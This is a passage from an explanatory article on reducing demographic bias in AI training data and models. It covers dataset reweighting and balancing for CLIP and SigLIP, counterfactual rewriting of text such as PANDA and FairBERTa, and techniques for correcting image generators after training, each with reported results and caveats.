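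After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, one slightly higher and the other slightly lower. OpenAI also continued training the filtered version of GLIDE on the reweighted data. It reports that, on the prompts where it had found a problem, the images became much closer to those of the unfiltered version, but it gives no figures. The evidence that reweighting fixed the data is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fixed the generator.

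The reweighting used no gender labels, although counting gender words had revealed the problem. The classifier received only images and the name of the set each one came from, so the same weights can also correct distortions that nobody has thought to measure. But without counting gender words, a developer might not have known that reweighting was needed or whether it had worked.

OpenAI's reweighting also corrected only the bias that filtering had added, because its reference was the company's own unfiltered data, in which chief executives were mostly men. Choi and colleagues had used a balanced dataset as their reference. OpenAI said fixing the original bias was a difficult problem beyond the scope of the work, and later tried to reduce it by changing users' prompts.

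For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content. This kept more training images and reduced the bias against generating images of women, though the card doesn't state by how much. By default, DALL·E 3 disproportionately generated images of people who looked white, female and young.

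### Balancing many associations at once

Real collections contain hundreds of occupations, and people belong to several groups at once. In *CLIP the Bias*, Google DeepMind researchers developed a method for this problem called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. It chooses a weight *q* for each pair of image and caption, subject to two kinds of constraint:

|E[*q*(*s* − π)]| ≤ ε<sub>R</sub>

|E[*q*(*s* − π)*y*]| ≤ ε<sub>D</sub>

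E means the average over the whole collection. For gender, *s* is 1 if the example shows a man and 0 if it doesn't, π is the target share of men, and *y* is 1 if the example shows a particular occupation. The two ε values are small tolerances. The upper constraint limits representation bias, a first-order statistic because it involves one trait. The lower one limits association bias, a second-order statistic because it involves two traits. M4 applies the upper constraint to every group and the lower one to every combination of group and occupation.

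In the collection of 200 images, with a target of 50%, each man contributes 0.5 to the average and each woman −0.5. Before weighting, the upper average is (120 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.1. The lower average, which counts only engineers, is (80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.15. M4 optimises the weights to bring both averages close to zero while changing the data as little as possible. It processes examples one after another, so it can handle collections with billions of images. If the constraints conflict, it allows some violations but penalises them.

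The researchers limited each example's weight to between 0 and 1 and used it as the probability of keeping that example. Kamiran and Calders had also proposed this kind of sampling as an alternative to weights. Balancing the small collection only by removing images would leave 20 of the 80 male engineers, 40 of the 60 other women, and 120 of the 200 images overall. The researchers could keep about 90% of their much larger collection, probably because most web images don't show an identifiable man or woman.

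The researchers chose sampling over weighting because earlier studies had found that it tends to work better. Others doubt that weights have much effect on very large models, since a model that fits every example perfectly will do so whatever the weights. The researchers argue that this concern matters less for a model that sees billions of examples only a few times each.

M4 needs attribute labels, which the researchers got by running a classifier on the images and searching the captions for gender and occupation words. Each source often provides information that the other lacks. The caption "female judge sentencing" names a gender and an occupation that the classifier may miss, while the caption "archery bow and arrow aim" doesn't indicate that the archer is a woman.

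The researchers balanced these two sets of labels separately because merging them can hide a bias. In their made-up example, each group has four image-caption pairs. The occupation appears in two images and one caption for one group, and in no images and two captions for the other. If a developer counts the occupation as present whenever either the image or the caption contains it, both groups have it in half their pairs and the data looks balanced. But the images a model learns from would still show the occupation in only one group.

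### Objects as proxies

Balancing gender and occupation may not be enough if objects are also associated with gender. A model could link pilots with men even when half the pilots in its data are women, because cockpits look like machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore used a language model to identify 42 objects that might connect gender and occupation, including briefcases, tools, sewing and computers. In one version of the data, they also removed the associations between gender and these objects.

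The researchers trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, each on a billion pairs of images and captions. To measure representation bias, they tested whether the models matched 8,000 varied pictures, such as one of a car, better with "man" or with "woman". A model should have no preference when the picture gives no evidence of gender. Adding the proxies often reduced the preference for men more than balancing gender and occupation alone, but it left more association bias. The researchers think the extra constraints competed with the original ones.

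Balancing the data for only the last tenth of training worked well for representation bias but less well for association bias. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of training on balanced data, whether that came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

After balancing, the models recognised men and women in photographs about as well as before, so they could still match a picture with a caption that mentioned a mother.

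### What balancing did to quality

Balancing improved the models' ability to classify objects but made them worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Balancing had removed about a quarter of the detected adults from the data, and the researchers traced both effects to this loss. ImageNet, the standard test of object classification, contains few pictures of people, whereas about 40% of the pictures in the COCO retrieval test have captions that mention people. When the researchers removed pictures of people at random, classification improved and retrieval declined in the same way.

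They then repeated the comparison with better data and a newer design. They discarded pairs in which the caption didn't fit the image, and trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, on 10 billion examples. To measure association bias, they showed the model one man and one woman and had it choose which was the nurse, for example. The table gives the gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that gap was largest. FairFace and UTKFace contain faces, and MIAP contains people in more varied scenes.

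| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet classification | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, right picture among the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. Balancing reduced this to about 65%, so most of the bias remained. The gains in quality are so small that they might not recur in another training run, but they suggest that balancing does not have to make a model worse.

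Methods that act during or after training can reduce bias further. The researchers also tested M4 on census records, where a classifier predicts whether a person has a high income. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes was 18.6 percentage points without correction, 9.1 with M4, and 1.0 with a method that adds a fairness constraint during training. The error rate rose from 14.5% to 15.6% with M4 and to 16.4% with the constraint. The researchers conclude that balancing data helps but is insufficient, and recommend combining it with other methods.

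### From encoders to generators

CLIP and SigLIP are encoders that turn images and text into embeddings. They don't generate images, but image generators often depend on them. DALL-E 2 generates pictures from CLIP embeddings, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. Kuchlous and colleagues found that biased embeddings can skew a generator's output even when its own training images are balanced, so a developer may need to balance the encoder's data as well. LAION also used CLIP to select the image-text pairs in LAION-400M, so an encoder's bias could affect which images a generator learns from.

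Google DeepMind has since used the filtering techniques from *CLIP the Bias* to train a released model, SigLIP 2, on data drawn from 10 billion images (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether the model associated random objects with men or women, and measured representation bias as the distance from an even split. For one medium-sized version, this bias fell from 35.5% in the original SigLIP to 7.3%. The original therefore chose "men" for about 85.5% of the images, while SigLIP 2 chose one gender for about 57%. In a smaller version, the bias fell less, from 35.6% to 19.4%.

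SigLIP 2 differs from its predecessor in many other ways, including its losses and its use of multilingual text, so balancing may not explain all of the reduction in bias. Multilingual data alone is an unlikely explanation, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP had a bias of 37.3%. The experiments in *CLIP the Bias*, which changed only the data, also make balancing the most plausible cause.

Tschannen and colleagues don't report association bias, which had been harder to remove with M4. They also tested how well the model recognised household objects photographed in homes with different incomes. The largest difference in accuracy between income levels was 32.0 points for the original model and 31.1 for SigLIP 2. The only biases they describe targeting involve gender, and balancing men and women in the data doesn't add pictures of household objects from poor homes.

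SigLIP 2 can also serve as the part of a chatbot that processes images. Tschannen and colleagues connected it to Google's Gemma 2 language model and found that the combination answered questions about pictures better than one using the original SigLIP. They did not test the combination for bias, and *CLIP the Bias* did not test a generator, so neither study shows how much reducing bias in an encoder reduces it in the pictures or text that users see.

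## How can training text be rewritten to break stereotyped associations?

Counterfactual data augmentation can create new sentences about female engineers, whereas reweighting can only make existing ones count for more. A program copies a sentence, swaps the group it mentions for another, and adds the copy to the training data. For example, it might copy "The engineer said he would be late" as "The engineer said she would be late". Together, the two sentences don't train a language model to predict one pronoun more than the other.

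### Swapping words from a list

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early account of the method, uses a dictionary of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". For the sentence about the engineer, the program looks up each word, finds only "he" in the dictionary, replaces it with "she" and saves the new sentence alongside the original. Nobody has to label the people in the text or list the occupations, because the gendered words serve as labels and swapping them affects every occupation.

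"Her teacher was proud of her" is harder to rewrite with masculine pronouns because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". A program that always chose "him" would write "Him teacher was proud of him". *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains that the program can avoid this by first working out each word's grammatical role, which gives "His teacher was proud of him".

Swapping only the gendered words in a passage about Queen Elizabeth produces a king called Elizabeth. To avoid this, the 2018 method leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, but those sentences then keep their original bias. *It's All in the Name* proposes swapping the names as well, which fixes the mismatch, but the text is still false because it describes a king who never existed.

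Sentences that involve biology cause similar trouble. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who has hot flashes because of menopause, which the program rewrites to be about a man. The new sentence can be true, since some transgender men go through menopause, but many such sentences would teach a model the wrong idea of who usually does.

### Adding copies or replacing the originals

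Adding a swapped copy of every sentence roughly doubles the data, as *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, and more data usually means longer training. Counterfactual data substitution instead replaces the original sentence with the swapped one.

Substitution requires more care. Suppose the data has 100 passages about nurses, 80 of them with "she", and 100 about engineers, 20 of them with "she". Replacing every passage would just reverse the stereotypes. If the program instead swaps each passage with probability *q*, and the original share of "she" is *s*, the new share is

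*s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*q*,

which is one half at *q* = 0.5 whatever the value of *s*. A coin toss for each passage therefore balances every occupation, on average, without anyone calculating how skewed it was.

| Method | Passages | "She" for nurses | "She" for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 200 | 80% | 20% |
| Add a swapped copy of each passage | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| Replace every passage | 200 | 20% | 80% |
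| Replace half the passages at random | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| Replace half the "he" passages only | 200 | 90% | 60% |

Developers sometimes use the method in the last row because men appear more often than women in most text. The method increases mentions of women overall, but it also strengthens the stereotype about nurses.

### Training a model on human rewrites

Word lists work poorly for race and age. "Black" often describes a car or a coat, and a writer may convey someone's age by mentioning their school or grandchildren. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with a model trained on human rewrites.

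The PANDA dataset contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. To create it, 524 crowd workers rewrote passages from books, Wikipedia and other sources over five months. Each worker saw a passage, a word referring to a person and a new group for that person, then changed only what was necessary to make the person a member of that group. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, 15% race or ethnicity and 15% age.

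Qian and colleagues then trained a language model with 406 million parameters (adjustable internal settings) to imitate the workers. They call the model the "perturber" and the process of rewriting training data with it "perturbation augmentation". In one test, they gave it a passage about Queen Victoria's quarrels with her mother and told it to make "her" a man. The model changed her to King Victor and used the right pronouns throughout, but it didn't change the plan to marry Albert.

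An older rule-based program turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek", and another left it unchanged. On average, the perturber's output was 5.2 word changes away from the human version, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two older programs. The perturber isn't meant to change words like "surgeon" or "pink", which are linked to a gender only by stereotype, because the aim is to break those links.

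### FairBERTa

To test the effect on a language model, Qian and colleagues rewrote the training data of RoBERTa, a masked language model. Masked models learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. For each 256-token passage, they randomly picked one word referring to a person and a new group for that person, then replaced the original passage with the perturber's version. They trained FairBERTa on the rewritten text, once with 16 gigabytes and once with 160.

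The table compares it with RoBERTa on three bias tests. HolisticBias measures how often the model treats two descriptions of people, such as two ethnicities, significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. The association tests check whether the model links groups with particular concepts, and the table gives the share that found a significant link. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The ideal score is 50% on CrowS-Pairs and 0% on the others.

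| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 57.6% |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
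| Association tests | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |

FairBERTa did better in ten of the fourteen comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The results are consistent for gender and mixed for race and age. Qian and colleagues suspect age is harder because people express it in so many ways, including with numbers. The comparison at 160 gigabytes is also less controlled, because it used the RoBERTa model its developers had released, while Qian and colleagues trained the other three models themselves.

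Rewriting the data didn't make the model less capable. Across six standard language tasks, FairBERTa averaged 84.7 and RoBERTa 84.3 with the larger dataset.

Qian and colleagues also tried rewriting only the data for fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller dataset that prepares an existing model for a particular task. They measured how often a model's answer changed when the perturber changed the people in the question. The answer changed for 4.7% of questions with RoBERTa and 3.6% with FairBERTa, but for 3.2% with either model after fine-tuning on rewritten data. Rewriting the small task datasets therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement. However, this test favours the method, because the same perturber rewrote both the training data and the test questions.

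The method weakens every association with a group, including accurate ones. Qian and colleagues advise against using it for tasks such as detecting misinformation, where a model must distinguish the real Queen Victoria from an invented King Victor. They also warn that a hateful sentence about women may no longer count as hate speech once it is rewritten to be about men, so its original label can become wrong.

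### Experiments on very small models

Few researchers can afford to repeat an experiment like FairBERTa, which was trained on 256 graphics processors. For a cheaper alternative, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. The words come from sources such as children's books, subtitles and conversations with children. The model resembles BERT, the masked model on which RoBERTa is based, but takes about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train instead of more than 500.

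They first checked that the small model was a reasonable stand-in. They applied the same bias treatments to BERT and to the small model after training, and compared the changes in bias and language ability. The correlation was 0.98. This probably overstates the similarity, because the statistic uses whichever combination of the two scores matches best, and they tried only a handful of treatments.

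They then trained the small model from scratch on different versions of the text. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word enlarged the collection by about 59%. To find out whether the swaps or the repetition mattered, they also trained a model on text with the same number of random duplicates instead. They compared all the models over the same number of training steps, so a larger collection didn't mean more training.

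Trhlik and colleagues plot the bias scores as curves and describe the differences in words, so the table gives directions and rough sizes.

| Change to the training text | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped copies | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then close to normal |
| Add random duplicates | Slightly lower | Similar loss to swapped copies |
| Rewrite passages with Qian and colleagues' perturber | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |
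| Delete toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Smaller reduction | Similar loss to deleting toxic ones |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |

The two controls, random duplication and random deletion, are the most valuable part of the study. More capable models tend to score as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLM models and 0.75 among 16 standard ones, so a treatment could appear to reduce bias just by making the model worse. Random duplicates reduced the model's ability about as much as swapped copies did but barely reduced its bias, so the swaps must have had an effect of their own. The result for swapped copies also held when Trhlik and colleagues repeated the training with four random starting points. They don't describe similar repeats for the other treatments.

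The perturber changed 85% of the passages, nearly always by changing someone's gender. It changed race in only 6% of them, and Trhlik and colleagues left out age because the perturber made more mistakes with it. They think the perturber worked better than plain swapping because it produced more varied wording and covered more groups. Another possible reason is that about a third of the gender changes made the person non-binary or left their gender unspecified. These changes often use "they", which removes the clue to gender instead of reversing it.

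Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.4% of the collection. Surprisingly, deleting them reduced bias much more than rewriting them did. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, may have introduced its own style and biases. They had also told it to keep each sentence's meaning, and a polite sentence can still express a stereotype. Deletion is also risky, because filters for offensive text tend to remove harmless mentions of minorities too, and the bias score wouldn't measure that loss.

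These results are weak evidence about chatbots, which write whole answers instead of filling gaps. Chatbots are also trained on far more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models, more than 100,000 times as much as was used for the small models here. Trhlik and colleagues say masked models can't replace generative ones in this research, and they recommend using the small models only to find promising methods to test on larger ones.

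### What the bias scores miss

The bias score in these experiments is the average of scores on two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. StereoSet offers three ways to fill a gap in a sentence: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated word. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite, and 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful word as more likely than the unrelated one.

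A model that chose at random would get a perfect 50 for bias. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example of this problem, a version of BERT from which an earlier method had erased gender information in the model's activations. Its stereotype score was 49.2, almost ideal, but its language score was 50.3, so it chose a sensible word about as often as a coin toss would.

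The benchmarks also contain flawed questions, and they often give conflicting results. In the same paper, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a StereoSet score of 63.2, which suggests a strong gender bias, and a CrowS-Pairs score of 51.5, which suggests hardly any. Neither benchmark tests the model on writing a story or giving advice, so a better score doesn't guarantee less biased text.

### Adding context to the swapped sentences

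Swapping gendered words in training text without further rewriting can weaken a model's language ability. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to swapped sentences that are too simple or too different from the model's original training text. Their method, Context-CDA, first swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then has an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rephrase each sentence with more context.

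They then use the smaller model, which is the one they want to correct, to filter the results. They group several rephrasings of each sentence by meaning and measure how uncertain the smaller model is about which meaning is right. They discard the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

The combined score in the table penalises a model for losing either fairness or fluency. If *L* is the language score and *S* the stereotype score, it is

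*L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50.

| Model | Training | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| BERT | Plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
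| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 50.8 |

Plain swapping made BERT worse overall, because the loss of fluency outweighed a small reduction in bias. The main benefit of Context-CDA is that it avoided most of that loss. It also reduced bias slightly more than plain swapping did, except on CrowS-Pairs with GPT-2, where there was almost no bias to remove.

The generative models that Parihar and colleagues tested include GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Llama's stereotype score fell over the first 25 passes through the data and then levelled off. For GPT-2, they counted the male and female words among the 20 gendered words to which the model assigned the highest probability at a given point in a sentence. The most common split was 7 male and 13 female words before fine-tuning, and 8 and 12 after fine-tuning with either method. This change is tiny, and both splits lean towards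 women, although the paper describes the result as reducing a skew towards men.

When researchers fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 for practical tasks, such as recognising someone's occupation from a biography, Context-CDA generally reduced bias about as much as plain swapping. The large model's extra context had improved fluency scores, but it made little further difference to bias in these tasks.

### Cleaner data without less biased models

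In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting text makes it less biased, and then whether a model trained on the rewritten text is less biased. They used 50 million tokens of news, Wikipedia and other web text. Their software counts the words that refer to each group, deletes strongly worded stereotypes, and replaces words for an overrepresented group with words for an underrepresented one.

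They compared two ways of swapping. The simple version uses word lists and changes each eligible sentence with 50% probability. The careful version skips sentences that seem to be about politics or history, usually uses a language model to choose the replacement word, and then uses a language model to check the result for grammatical and factual errors. One person judged 100 sentences from each version, counting leaving a sentence unchanged as correct if a swap would have been wrong.

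The table also shows how far the groups' shares of the words are from equal. With *M* groups, this imbalance is

½ Σ |share of group − 1/*M*|,

so 0 means perfect balance.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Simple | 38% | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 16% | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Simple | 34% | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
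| Age | Careful | 2% | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Simple | 30% | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 6% | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

The simple method made the wrong decision for most sentences, and almost always for religion. Görge and colleagues explain that a gendered pronoun is often incidental to what a sentence is about, whereas writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters. For example, "he" can be changed to "she" in a sentence about an engineer reviewing code, but a sentence about a rabbi in a synagogue stops making sense if the religion is changed. The careful method avoided many of these errors mostly by changing very little, so the imbalance in age and religion remained almost the same.

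The simple method also seems to have overcorrected for gender. The original text had 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones. Changing at least one male word to a female one in each of 190,000 sentences would leave at most 402,000 male words and at least 425,000 female ones. An imbalance of 0.121 therefore means about 62% of the gendered words were female after the change.

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three generative models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the gender-swapped text. Unlike many earlier researchers, they also fine-tuned each model on the original text, to separate the effect of the swaps from that of any further training. For a third comparison, they replaced the gendered words in the text with neutral ones, such as "they".

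To measure bias in the models' writing, the researchers had each model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male occupations. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of results is the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. The last two columns give the share of gendered words in the completions that were female.

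| Fine-tuning text | HellaSwag | Stereotypes preferred, CrowS-Pairs | Female words, "female" jobs | Female words, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 64.1% | 71% | 21% |
| Original | 53.6% | 60.3% | 60% | 20% |
| Neutral words | 54.9% | 64.1% | 55% | 23% |
| Simple swaps | 54.0% | 63.1% | 85% | 64% |
| Careful swaps | 54.6% | 62.5% | 74% | 47% |

Fine-tuning on the original, biased text reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs more than fine-tuning on carefully swapped text did. Comparing only the first and last rows of that column would miss this and make the swapping appear responsible for the reduction. The original text also gave this model the best result on two of the other three standard bias tests. Görge and colleagues argue that much of the improvement in earlier studies may have come from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning itself may also explain the loss of ability, since every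 kind lowered the HellaSwag score by a similar amount.

The completions show a clearer effect. After careful swapping, the model used male and female words almost equally for stereotypically male jobs, which neither the original nor the neutral text achieved. For stereotypically female jobs, it used more female words than before. Replacing only "he" passages produces this pattern. Halving the share of male words would have raised the female share from 71% to about 86% for stereotypically female jobs and from 21% to about 61% for stereotypically male jobs. Simple swapping raised them to 85% and 64%. The close match may be partly luck, because the model had learned most of its associations from other text, but it suggests that swapping in both directions would have worked better.

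The fine-tuning text was also very small, at 18.7 million tokens. Görge and colleagues think this may be too little to override what a model learned in pretraining, and recommend correcting the pretraining data where possible. FairBERTa and the BabyLM experiments did this, but only with masked models. The studies of generative models used fine-tuning, so they don't show how rewriting the pretraining data would affect a large chatbot.

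## How can attribute labels correct a model that is already trained?

Balanced or rewritten data only helps if someone trains a model on it. Pretraining is expensive, and many developers start from another organisation's model, often trained on data they can't see. People also disagree about what counts as fair. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, point out that each definition of fairness would need its own dataset and model. Correcting a finished model avoids this. The developer chooses a target distribution, meaning the group proportions the model should produce, and can change it later without collecting new data.

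### How a picture forms

An image generator starts from random noise. At each step, a network uses the embedding from the text encoder to estimate the noise in the current picture, and the generator subtracts part of it:

*z*<sub>next</sub> = *z* − ε(*z*, prompt)

Here *z* is the current picture and ε is the part to subtract. After about 20 to 40 such steps, a clear picture remains. The early steps form the broad outline and much of what makes a person look male or female. A developer can change the noise estimate, the networks, the embedding, or the activations, which are the numbers a network's layers pass to one another.

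Friedrich and colleagues' method, Fair Diffusion, uses a table of occupations with known biases. When a prompt contains one of these occupations, such as "firefighter", the program picks a gender at random in the target proportions. At each step, it then adds a term to the noise estimate that pushes the picture towards "female" and away from "male", or the reverse. This requires no retraining or labelled images, but someone has to discover each bias and add it to the table.

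### Fine-tuning towards a target distribution

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) object in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that such a table can't help with occupations it doesn't list. They instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, to produce the target proportions by itself.

Their program generates a batch of 24 pictures from one prompt, which asks for a photo of the face of a person in a given occupation. It finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that the face is a woman's. The program then gives each picture a target gender. It considers many random draws of 24 genders from the target distribution, and assigns the genders in each draw to the pictures in the way that would change the pictures least. A picture's target is the gender it receives most often, but the program ignores the picture if it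 receives that gender in fewer than 80% of draws.

If the goal is for half the pictures to show women, the program gives the 10 most female-looking pictures in a batch of 24 the target "woman", gives the 10 most male-looking the target "man", and ignores the other 4. If the batch shows 22 men and 2 women, 8 of the pictures of men therefore get the target "woman". Of the 22 pictures of men, these 8 have the lowest probability of showing a man according to the classifier, so they need the smallest change.

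The loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*<sub>align</sub> + λ₁*L*<sub>image</sub> + λ₂*L*<sub>face</sub>

*L*<sub>align</sub> = −(1/*N*) Σ log *h*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*N* is the number of pictures in the batch, and *h* is the classifier's probability that picture *x*<sub>*i*</sub> has its target gender *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. The sum leaves out the ignored pictures. *L*<sub>image</sub> grows as a picture differs more from the one the original model would have generated from the same noise, and has less weight where the face needs to change. *L*<sub>face</sub> grows as a face differs more from the most similar real face in a photo collection. The λ values set the balance between the parts.

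The method uses attribute labels to train its classifiers, taking gender labels from CelebA and race labels from FairFace. The race classifiers confused several of FairFace's categories, so Shen and colleagues merged them into four: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined group of white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. A generator could therefore get a perfect score for race without ever producing an image of a Latino person.

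They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups, so a gender score of 0.67 means a split of about 83% to 17%.

| Model | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias across gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Corrected for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Corrected for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
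| Corrected for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The score of 0.23 is closer to balance than it looks, because Shen and colleagues measured gender on only 60 pictures per occupation. With that few pictures, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance.

Correcting bias in one attribute can increase bias in another. Correcting race made gender bias slightly worse, and correcting both reduced the share of generated people aged about 40 or over from 20% to 15%. Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25% for that age group and reached 24.8%. They applied the target within each combination of gender and race, because the model could otherwise have met it by generating young white women and old Black men.

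The correction carried over only partly to differently worded prompts. On 40 prompts taken from real captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", race bias fell from 0.39 to 0.30.

A model can also lower this loss without changing what people see. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the network that removes noise, the classifier labelled some faces as one gender when they still looked like the other to a person. They recommend fine-tuning the text encoder instead, as they did for the results in the table. Training only five artificial words to place before every prompt still reduced gender bias to 0.24.

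Fine-tuning took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, far less compute than pretraining takes. But it requires access to the model's weights, and a developer who wants a different target has to fine-tune the model again.

### Changing the prompt's embedding

FairImagen, by Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, leaves the model alone and edits the embedding of each prompt. It first needs a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer". From their embeddings, it calculates a projection *P* that minimises

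−Tr(*P*<sup>T</sup>Σ*P*) + λ‖*BP*‖²

Σ describes how the embeddings vary, and each row of *B* describes the average embedding of one group. The left-hand term rewards the projection for keeping that variation, and the right-hand term penalises it for keeping the group averages. Multiplying a new prompt's embedding by *PP*<sup>T</sup> removes much of what distinguishes the groups.

Removal alone can produce people of ambiguous gender, such as a man who looks feminine. FairImagen therefore adds back a random amount of a group's direction, so that the person looks more like one gender or the other.

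Fu and colleagues tested it with Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 occupations, with 12 pictures for each. Their fairness score runs from 0 (only one group) to 1 (equal shares). For gender it rose from 0.167 to 0.56, meaning the rarer gender went from about 8% of the pictures to 28%. For race it rose from 0.193 to 0.389. An automatic rating of image quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541, and a score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.785 to 0.771.

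Writing the group into each prompt worked better, with a gender score of 0.732 and slightly higher image quality than the original model. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because someone has to tailor the prompts by hand. The tailored prompts also added women to pictures of "a middle ages blacksmith", whereas FairImagen produced mostly men. Adding "Please avoid gender bias" to the prompt raised the score only to 0.292.

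In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) keep adjusting the text embedding while the picture forms. Their method, Text Embedding Steering, starts with a rough preview of each picture. CLIP ranks the previews by how male or female they look, and the program assigns half of them to each gender. During the early and middle steps, the program estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare the estimate with "a male person" and "a female person". It then adjusts the embedding to bring the picture closer to its assigned gender, while penalising changes that make the person look less like, for example, a doctor.

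On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this reduced an imbalance score from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race, across six occupations. But each picture took 37.3 seconds to generate instead of 3.2, and the method needed almost three times as much memory.

The evidence on quality is less clear. A standard measure of realism improved from 259 to 226 after the gender correction (lower is better). But it compares the pictures with FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by race, gender and age, so more balanced pictures could score better without looking more realistic. In Kim and colleagues' test with reworded prompts, the same measure worsened from 275 to 304. The original model's scores in that test are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so one set may be a copying error.

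### Steering a generator's activations

*EquiSteer* describes how to correct the activations in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words influence each part of the picture. To find the directions for gender, the researchers used 126 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". For each race, they used 210 pairs in which only one prompt mentions the race. The prompts state the attribute, so nobody has to label the pictures.

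The program first checks whether the prompt already specifies the attribute. It measures how strongly the activations point along each group's direction, and if the result is above a threshold, it leaves the picture alone. Otherwise it picks a group at random and changes each activation *c* to

*c*′ = (*I* − *UU*<sup>T</sup>)*c* + α*s*

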